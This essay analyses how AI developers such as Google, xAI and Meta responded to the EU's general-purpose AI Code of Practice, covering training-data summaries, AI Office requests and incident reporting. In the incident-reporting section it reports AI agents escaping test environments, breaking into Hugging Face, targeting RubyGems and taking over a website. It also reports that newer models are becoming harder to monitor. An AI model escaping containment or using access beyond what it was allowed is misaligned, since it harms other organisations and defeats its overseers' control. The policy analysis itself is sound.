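Google was a prominent critic of the drafts. In February 2025 its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", according to Nover, in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. By 30 July he thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, and Google agreed to sign. He still warned in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could hold back AI in Europe if they departed from EU copyright law, slowed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

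The copyright complaint has some basis. The Act does not specifically require the Code's contact point and complaints procedure for copyright holders, although the measure on crawling websites mostly explains how to respect opt-outs that EU law already recognises.

The worry about approvals is weaker, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter requires the developer to prepare a report on the model's systemic risks before placing the model on the market (Jones Day, 2025). Writing the report could delay a release, but the developer still decides when the report is ready.

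The chairs had already made concessions on trade secrets to companies like Google. Developers have 14 days to answer requests for information from businesses that build on their models, but legal safeguards for confidential information apply. They need only "consider" whether to publish anything beyond the summary of training content, according to Kennedys. The Act requires both the summary and the information for other businesses, so Google would have had to provide them even if it had refused to sign.

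This probably explains why Google signed a text it disliked. If it had refused, most of what worried it would have remained, and it would have had to find its own way to prove compliance. Google had withdrawn from individual fact-checking commitments in the disinformation code, but the AI Code only allowed signatories to reject whole chapters, and Google accepted them all.

### xAI's single chapter

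A day later, xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said it supported AI safety but called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach".

xAI's copyright objection is much the same as Google's and has the same limited basis. It is harder to see what in the transparency chapter could do such damage to innovation, because the chapter's main tool is a form on which companies record information about their models, and the Act requires most of that information anyway. xAI may have been objecting to the Act itself, since its statement criticised the Act and the Code together.

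xAI signed the safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models and requires risk assessments, protection against theft and, in many cases, outside evaluation. A company that only wanted less work would be unlikely to choose this chapter, so xAI's stated support for safety deserves some credit. By leaving out the copyright chapter, xAI gained more freedom to decide how to respect authors' rights when it collects training data.

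### Meta's refusal

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the first list of signatories came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He did not say which measures he meant.

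The law was still somewhat uncertain when Meta refused to sign, because the Commission had not yet found the Code adequate and lawyers disagreed about whether it could extend the Code to non-signatories. But Meta could have waited for answers, because there was no deadline for signing. The Commission published guidelines on key terms in the Act the same day Meta refused. Refusing also created uncertainty, because nobody knew whether investigators would use the Code as a baseline, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) pointed out. The firm suggested that developers might want to refer to the Code when working out how to comply, so Meta may still have to compare its practices with it.

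Kaplan's second reason is better. The Code goes further than the Act on outside evaluation and copyright complaints. A company that does not sign can leave out these measures if it meets the Act's duties in another way, so refusing gave Meta a legal benefit. "Far beyond" is still an exaggeration, because much of the Code explains duties already in the Act.

Meta had a third objection. In February, Kaplan had said that the draft created "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Agence Europe, 2025). At the time, Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. A company that does this cannot control what people later do with their copies, so it has a harder time reducing risk after release than OpenAI, which runs its main models on its own servers.

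This objection has since become much weaker. Meta released its first Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish that version's weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Meta's business now looks more like those of the companies that signed, but Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories that month.

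Meta's refusal was also part of a wider campaign against EU rules. In February 2025 a Meta policy director blamed strict regulation for the slow arrival of the company's AI glasses in Europe, Nover reported. Kaplan opened his July statement with "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to TipRanks. Mistral's chief executive had apparently backed the same appeal, but Mistral signed the Code, so wanting a delay does not by itself explain Meta's refusal.

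Refusing was also easier for Meta than for most companies. It earns its money mainly from advertising, so it had fewer business customers asking for proof that its models complied with EU law. It still risks a large fine if the Commission finds a breach. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.3 billion (PPC Land, 2026). A full year at that rate would put the maximum fine under the AI Act at nearly $7 billion, though signing would not have lowered that maximum.

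### No Chinese developers

TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and the European Commission's September 2026 list had none either. DeepSeek and Alibaba are absent from both.

Without a public statement like Kaplan's, one can only guess at the Chinese companies' reasons. They release many of their models with open weights, and if a model qualifies as open source and poses no systemic risk, its developer has fewer duties for the Code to help with. Some may also earn too little in Europe to care about a good relationship with the AI Office, much like the file-sharing sites that stayed outside the EU Internet Forum. Neither explanation would excuse the developer of a highly capable model with many European users.

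Chinese companies can sign EU codes on AI. Lenovo, a computer maker, has signed the separate code on labelling AI-generated content. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed neither code, which makes it less likely that they stayed out of the general-purpose Code because of something in its text.

### Opposition from Washington

The American companies that signed did so against their government's wishes. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris in February 2025, called for a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it". After the EU and the United States reached a trade deal that summer, the US commerce secretary did not rule out further talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies". When the list of signatories came out, the administration accused the Commission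 of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

"Forcing" is too strong a word, since Meta refused to sign, although the Commission had warned companies that didn't sign to expect closer scrutiny. The administration was really objecting to the AI Act, which does bind American companies. The Code was one of the few parts of the system that those companies could turn down.

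Washington's opposition does not seem to have changed many decisions, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed. Meta may have felt safer refusing because it could expect political support at home. But Kaplan appealed to European businesses in his statement, and there is no direct evidence that the administration influenced him.

The accusation also looks weaker because the administration later set up its own voluntary arrangement that a company could find awkward to refuse. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for government review before release. Officials then pressed Meta by email to take part, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

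### Does Meta object to codes in general?

Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to the US reviews by late June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on testing before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give it early access. Meta was therefore reluctant in the US as well as in Europe. The company may have been delaying rather than refusing, since the quotation in Hale's (2026) headline, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that an agreement was close.

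Meta was also not among the first 100 signatories of the EU's AI Pact, an earlier voluntary scheme that encouraged companies to apply the AI Act's principles before the law took effect. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had joined, according to *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact*. Meta was therefore slower than its competitors to make voluntary commitments about AI models both before and after July 2025.

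Meta has been more cooperative on content. As Facebook, it joined the EU Internet Forum and the hate speech code, and it stayed in the disinformation code when X left. On 28 July 2026 it announced that it would sign the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, five days before the AI Act's duties on marking such content began to apply.

The labelling code is demanding. For images, audio and video, companies that supply AI tools must attach signed metadata and add an imperceptible watermark. They must also provide a way to detect the marks, and a company of Meta's size must provide it free of charge, according to PPC Land. Meta therefore does not reject every detailed code under the AI Act.

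Meta's reasons for signing the transparency code resemble those OpenAI and Anthropic gave for signing the general-purpose Code. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta's head of European policy wrote that the company had been working on identifying and labelling AI content since February 2024 and was already developing standards with others in the industry. He also warned against "additional regulatory complexity", much as Google had when it signed the same code four days earlier.

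According to the European Commission (2026), by 18 November 2026 Meta had signed only the section for suppliers of AI tools. It had not signed the section for publishers of AI-generated content, which covers visible labels on deepfakes. This was normal for an AI developer, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same choice. Amazon and xAI had signed neither section, so xAI took less part in the EU's AI codes than its partial signature in 2025 might suggest.

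PPC Land argued that a company can reject one code and accept the other "without contradiction". That is right, because the codes concern different duties. The labelling code covers the output of Meta's products, while the general-purpose Code also covers how the company trains and tests its models and what it reports about them to a regulator.

Meta does accept some commitments about its models. On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The four-point plan focuses on internal controls and independent audits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had proposed the accord to Trump and then drafted it, according to reports cited by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had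 both signed the EU's Code, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord.

Zuckerberg's role makes it hard to believe that Meta opposes outside checks in principle. The EU's Code and Trump's AI pact differ in who writes the rules and who enforces them, as the headline of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) indicates. A company that signs the Code accepts a text written by independent experts, and the Commission checks whether it keeps its promises and can fine it under the AI Act.

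Meta's objection in 2025 went beyond particular clauses, but it did not extend to codes in general. Meta has tended to sign texts that commit it to work it is already doing or that it helped to write, and to hold back when a government wants to look inside its models. If that reading is right, a few amendments to the copyright or evaluation measures would probably not persuade Meta to sign the Code.

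## August 2025 to December 2026: what signatories and non-signatories have done

Developers of general-purpose AI models had legal duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Their conduct before and after that date gives some idea of whether the law was enough on its own. The best evidence comes from summaries of training data, because companies must publish them and anyone can check whether they have.

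### Training-data summaries before enforcement

Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train a model, following a template from the AI Office. In it, providers list the names of their web crawlers and the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, by volume of content. This should help copyright holders and others find out whether they have rights to enforce.

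A company must publish the summary whether or not it has signed the Code, which has no measures on how to fill in the summary. A company that publishes no summary therefore breaks the Act, but its failure to publish is only indirect evidence of how it treats the Code's measures.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models in early December. All three companies had signed the Code, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that each had published only a short passage about its training data. OpenAI's was a single sentence that mentioned the public internet, data from partners, and material from users and trainers, but gave no quantities and named no websites.

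Open Future found this especially troubling because the companies had acknowledged the duty when they signed. This criticism of their attitude is fair, although they would have had to provide the summary even if they had not signed.

It offered two explanations. The companies might have been waiting for a competitor to publish first, knowing that the Commission could not act until August 2026. They might also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same data, which is everything they can get from the public web. Summaries later appeared around the enforcement date, which fits the first explanation, but they still left out the names of websites, which the second could explain.

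By March 2026 a few developers had shown that publishing a summary of their training data was manageable. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five summaries using a framework they had based partly on software quality standards. Only Microsoft's summary, for its Phi model, failed. Hugging Face's passed, and the one for the Swiss AI project's Apertus model received straight A's. The researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

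If small teams could do this, workload was a poor excuse for companies as large as Google. Legal risk is a more likely obstacle, because a commercial developer facing copyright lawsuits has more to lose from listing its sources than a research project that planned to disclose them from the start.

### The summaries that appeared by August 2026

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, repeated the exercise on a larger scale when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them against the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. The lab also judged that 20 models lacked a summary, not counting older models whose deadline is in 2027.

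Most summaries got about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. They contained some information, but seldom enough for a reader to act on. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version. The archive changes over time, so a publisher cannot tell whether its pages were in the copy a company used.

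AIAL concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The missing websites support this, since the template explicitly calls for them. Other faults may be partly due to the template, which allows broad ranges where Open Future had wanted exact figures. The grades are the lab's own, and a C does not mean that the Commission would find a breach.

The count of missing summaries is less certain than the count of published ones. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, one summary might cover both. AIAL leaned towards treating them as separate models and described its count as preliminary.

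The table combines AIAL's findings with those of Open Future and Blankvoort and colleagues.

| Company | Position on the Code | Training-data summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | None by March 2026; by August, one for Luna but not Sol, on a general help page |
| Google | Signed in full | None by March; by August, single documents covering whole families of models |
| Mistral | Signed in full | A short passage in December 2025; by August, separate summaries for each model, but no crawler names |
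| Anthropic | Signed in full | By August, separate summaries for each model, with vague wording and no scraped domains |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | A failing grade for Phi in March; vague wording about filtering in August |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | None by March; by August, one for Grok that did not mention removing child sexual abuse material |
| MiniMax | Not signed | The only Chinese developer for which AIAL found a summary |
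| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei | Not signed | None found by August |

Signatories did not clearly do better than xAI, which had rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Google and xAI all published nothing until some time after March, and the summaries they then produced had obvious gaps.

The Chinese developers' absence stands out more. Many release their models' weights, but this does not exempt them from publishing a summary. Their absence fits the idea that some have little stake in good relations with the AI Office. AIAL may also have missed a few of their summaries, since it had trouble finding even Google's and Anthropic's pages.

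There is too little evidence to say whether Meta, the largest developer to refuse the Code, did better or worse than the developers that signed it. AIAL did not discuss Meta in its August findings.

The timing is more revealing than the differences between companies. From August 2025 to March 2026, most leading developers published no summaries, although the law required them. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each published at least one. The duty had not changed, but the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them. The Commission's informal questions to companies about copyright may also have contributed, but the change is hard to explain without the approaching power to fine.

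Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that listing data will not make companies accountable if they don't disclose the practices and reasons behind their choices. Even a complete list of websites, for example, would not show why a company kept some pages and discarded others.

### Evidence on the Code's own commitments

Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, so researchers cannot grade the frameworks and reports the way AIAL graded the training-data summaries.

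The material companies do publish is hard to interpret. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. This was the company's own account. OpenAI and Anthropic also had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so their continued publication does not show that signing changed anything.

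A better test would be a measure that companies were not already following. One candidate is Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the Commission department that includes the AI Office, explains that a company must assign four roles:

- overseeing how it manages risk;
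- owning particular risks;
- supporting and monitoring the people who own them;
- checking independently that the system works.

The company must describe this division of roles in its safety framework, so the AI Office can check whether it has done so. But the report meant to clarify how signatories should read the measure came out only on 28 October 2026, more than a year after most of them had joined. A company that had divided the roles differently before then may simply have misunderstood the measure.

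Outside evaluation would be the most informative commitment to check, because developers fought hardest to make it voluntary. The Commission asked how much access developers gave to outside evaluators in its first formal questions, sent in August 2026, so the companies' reports presumably had not made this clear.

Signatories can also use a Signatory Taskforce to discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. Taking part shows that a company is willing to talk, but not that it carries out the measures.

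Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Two signatories could therefore follow the same measure and accept very different levels of risk. Martino Lena wants a public list of such choices. Companies would remain free to make their own choices but would have to disclose them, which would make companies easier to compare.

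### The first information requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office was "very cooperative" before August 2026. The tone changed on 24 August, three weeks after the Office's powers began, when it sent its first formal requests for information. All recipients had to answer questions about the general duties, and those whose models posed systemic risk got additional questions.

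Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions on copyright. By then the Commission's list of signatories had shrunk to 22, counting xAI, so at least nine of the companies it asked were not on the list. The Commission seems to have chosen companies because of these omissions, whether or not they had signed the code.

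Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers had not been sent the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This roughly matches what the Commission had promised signatories. But a developer could have had close contact without signing, and the Commission has not published figures showing whether signatories got fewer requests.

If a company does not answer a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine for not answering only after that. The AI Office has meanwhile opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models, according to Mätzler. These could matter a good deal, since the Office otherwise depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

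### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an AI agent (a model acting on its own to complete a task) escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

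Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had such a requirement for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion and disclosed it publicly. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report of it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim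 that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

Accounts differ over whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a discussion forum. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that it had, while Euractiv later wrote that it had not. Euractiv had been in direct contact with the Commission, so its version seems more reliable.

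OpenAI may have broken no rule by not reporting the second and third incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Agents chatting on a neglected website are unlikely to qualify. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty narrowly, which would also explain why it reported only the gravest case, the Hugging Face intrusion. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this intrusion was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be.

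The Code requires more than the Act here. Signatories must consider "near misses" when they look for systemic risks, and must reconsider their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. Hennis points out that the term does not appear in the Act. The Code also suggests watching public forums and software repositories for signs of how people use a model, and the two lesser incidents took place there. As a signatory, OpenAI should at least have considered what those incidents meant for its risk assessment. It may have done so, but outsiders can't tell because the assessment goes to the AI Office.

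The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the Code contains the same assurance. This makes reporting less risky, but a report can still attract questions, bad publicity and lawsuits, which gives a company reason to stay silent about a doubtful case.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, also faults the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after a report, which leaves the company involved largely to investigate itself. Outsiders examined the Hugging Face case, but their investigations were voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. In the RubyGems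 case, the mandatory reporting system did not produce a report even after the researchers published their findings.

In mid-September OpenAI disclosed more cases of models behaving unexpectedly and announced an internal procedure for reporting incidents faster. By then the Commission had publicly warned developers to take reporting seriously, and the RubyGems story had come out. The change looks more like a response to public exposure than a result of signing the Code a year earlier.

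### Whether the Act covers testing

The Commission then asked about the incidents themselves. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, the same day that one topic was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

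By late November the Commission had asked for more information, according to a news report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission may not have the power to punish what it finds. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers disagree about how this exemption applies when a model escapes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives a detailed account.

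Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that treating an escape as putting a product into service would be "a bit of a stretch".

An unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU.

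Scannell's argument is stronger on the wording, because a company that loses control of a model has not offered it to anyone. But the Commission's reading better fits the purpose of the exemption. Parliament and the Council exempted testing to avoid burdening research, and an attack on another company's systems is no longer just research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model already on the market when the test took place. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks had already begun.

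OpenAI's notification does not establish whether it had to report the incident, since a company may report out of caution without accepting that it must. Signatories to the Code commit to a good deal of work before release, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so the Code does not fill the legal gap.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the investigations go ahead, the first companies to face formal proceedings over the safety of their models will both be full signatories. This would not show that signatories behave worse than others, because the two companies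 are also among the most advanced developers and had publicly disclosed their incidents.

### A small regulator and its critics

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models for it. But the unit has to judge the work of companies that know their own models far better than any outsider.

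In November, two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, in an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government. They asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with every power it has, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also complained, according to Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

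The second complaint is more convincing. The Commission had been using its powers for only three months when the letter appeared, and fining companies before reading their answers to its questions would risk defeat in court. But the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, and it learned of some incidents only because others exposed them. The Scientific Panel gave Virkkunen a similar warning in October. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel was concerned that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

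Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. This would reduce reliance on companies' own accounts. Martino Lena cautions, however, that access alone is not enough if the companies still define what "safe" means. Keeping teams there permanently would also require many more specialists than the evaluation unit had in July.

In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, discussed what the EU lost when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to claim damages. A fine under the AI Act would not compensate a company whose systems an escaped agent had damaged.

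Virkkunen has answered doubts about enforcement by pointing to the requests. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. She spoke before the open letter came out, and her remarks do not address its point about verification. The Office's appointment of a lead scientific adviser to support testing is a more direct response, though one adviser adds little capacity.

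## Does the record on terrorist content predict how AI developers behave?

By December 2026 the Commission had not yet fined any AI developer, but developers had enough of a record to compare with the platforms'. The platforms' behaviour since 2015 suggests five predictions. Three have broadly held, though one of those is so loose that it could hardly fail. It is too early to test the other two.

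### Large firms join when the law behind a request is credible

Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter joined the EU Internet Forum in 2015, when a law was still a long way off, and did more once the Commission began to threaten one. AI developers' duties were already law, so they knew the alternative to signing the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. Meta refused, but large AI firms as a group behaved as the record on terrorist content would predict.

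The record on terrorist content was a much worse predictor of what individual companies would do. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter had all made the same choice in 2015. Ten years later, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, Meta signed none of it, and xAI, which shares an owner with the former Twitter, signed one chapter.

Meta's attitude to officials had changed by 2024. *Ruling by bullying*, a review of research on threats of regulation, quotes a letter Mark Zuckerberg sent that year to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026). He wrote that "government pressure was wrong" during the Covid-19 pandemic and that the company was ready to push back if it happened again. He was writing about American pressure over users' posts, so the letter does not explain Meta's decision on the Code. But it is a reason not to predict a company's behaviour from what it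 did a decade earlier.

Companies also sign commitments when there is no credible legal threat. Meta and xAI both signed the American safety commitments of September 2026, although the White House announced no way of enforcing them and President Trump opposed federal legislation, as Duball reported. Joining is therefore weak evidence that a threat worked. But a promise without penalties is easy to make, so the American example does not show that either company would have signed the EU's Code without the AI Act.

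### Firms that stay out are hard to reach or think the terms exceed the law

Many of the services missing from the Forum were small file-sharing sites, and the Commission had no contact details for some of them. Twitter later left the disinformation code, which asked for much that no law specifically required. Among AI developers, Meta and xAI complained that the Code went too far, and the Chinese companies may earn too little in Europe to care about it.

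The prediction held, but that is weak evidence for it, because most companies that decline an invitation are either out of reach or unhappy with the terms. It also doesn't distinguish companies that refuse from those that sign. Google made much the same complaint about copyright as xAI and still signed all three chapters. Alibaba is also far better known than an obscure file-sharing site. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has explained why it didn't sign, so it's unclear whether they ignored the Code or read it and disagreed.

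### Companies deliver what someone counts, close to a deadline

Platforms' results on hate speech improved fastest in 2017, when the Commission was publishing their scores and threatening a law. The shared database of terrorist hashes may be another example of companies responding to pressure. Álvarez Ugarte quotes the legal scholar Sander, who concluded that the companies appeared to have timed the database to make regulation less likely after a critical review of their work on hate speech. They announced it in December 2016, the same month the Commission published the review's first results, which were poor, though the companies had presumably begun planning the database earlier.

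AI developers have behaved similarly. OpenAI, Google and xAI published their first training-data summaries only as enforcement approached. OpenAI's account of how its work matches the Code, which Daws reported, also came out just before enforcement began. This prediction held better than the others, with two refinements. Developers let the legal deadline of August 2025 pass and acted only as the deadline that carried a penalty approached. They also left the names of websites out of their summaries, so outsiders could count the summaries but didn't get much of the content that would have made them useful. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project are exceptions, since both published good summaries months before anyone could fine them.

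AI companies have a mixed record on an earlier set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which set up no system for checking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, at 92 percent, while 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' weights.

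That looks like a preference for visible work, but it is partly a result of the scoring. Companies that made no images or sound got full marks for labelling them, although the eight that did still averaged 84 percent. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. But companies averaged only 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though such schemes depend on publicity. Visibility alone was apparently not enough to make companies act, which suggests that the Commission's published scores mattered in 2017.

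### Cooperation does not prevent binding rules

The four large platforms removed almost everything Europol referred to them, and the Commission still proposed a law that covered them. AI developers could not go through the same sequence, because the AI Act set their duties before the Code was written.

The closest test is whether cooperation has since earned developers lighter rules. The EU postponed part of the AI Act in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. But enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule, even though most of the leading developers had signed the Code. Lawmakers also gave up the power to grant the Code general validity, a change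 that mainly helped companies that had refused to sign.

This fits the prediction but doesn't really test it. A proper test would need a new proposal for stricter duties, which the Commission could pursue or drop in light of what signatories had done. The United States offers no proper test either. Developers there have made voluntary commitments and Congress has passed no general AI law, but Trump opposed such a law anyway, so the companies' cooperation may have made no difference.

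### Outsiders change only when the law applies to them

Telegram and several little-known file-sharing sites took down terrorist content once national authorities ordered them to. German authorities had first sent requests and got no response. The closest parallel among AI developers is xAI, which rejected the code's transparency chapter but had published a summary for its Grok model by August 2026.

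The main evidence against the prediction comes from the Chinese developers. A year after the duty to publish summaries began, researchers found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or four other Chinese companies, so the prediction, read literally, has failed for them.

But Telegram removed content in response to individual orders, not the general duty under the Terrorist Content Regulation, which had applied to it for months before Spain sent its first removal order. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The Office sent its first formal requests only on 24 August 2026, and neither the Commission nor the companies have published the answers, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the Chinese companies respond to individual demands.

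TikTok's withdrawal of the TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU is a more recent precedent than the Forum. It came a few months after the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, a case that Álvarez Ugarte also discusses. Because TikTok has a large European business, its reaction is a better guide to Meta's behaviour than to DeepSeek's.

### Six differences between the episodes

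Even where a prediction held, AI developers may have had different reasons from the platforms, because their circumstances differed in at least six ways.

| | Platforms, 2015–2018 | AI developers, 2024–2026 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the law | The Commission threatened a new law | The AI Act already contained the duties | Platforms could hope to avoid duties, while developers could only choose how to meet them |
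| Who wrote the commitments | Largely the companies | Independent experts, after hearing from companies and others | A developer's signature covers measures it might not have chosen |
| How easily outsiders can observe results | Outsiders can compare removal rates, though mostly from companies' own figures | Anyone can read training-data summaries, but full safety reports go to the AI Office | Failures on safety may stay hidden for longer |
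| Number of companies | Europol identified more than 150 that hosted terrorist content | The Commission questioned more than 30 about copyright | The Commission can deal with most developers individually |
| Cost of compliance | Moderators and detection tools, a heavy burden for small firms | Testing and reports before release, and disclosures that may help copyright holders sue | The largest AI developers may have more to lose by complying |
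| US pressure | American politicians threatened the same platforms | The US administration attacked the EU's rules | Companies could expect more support at home if they refused |

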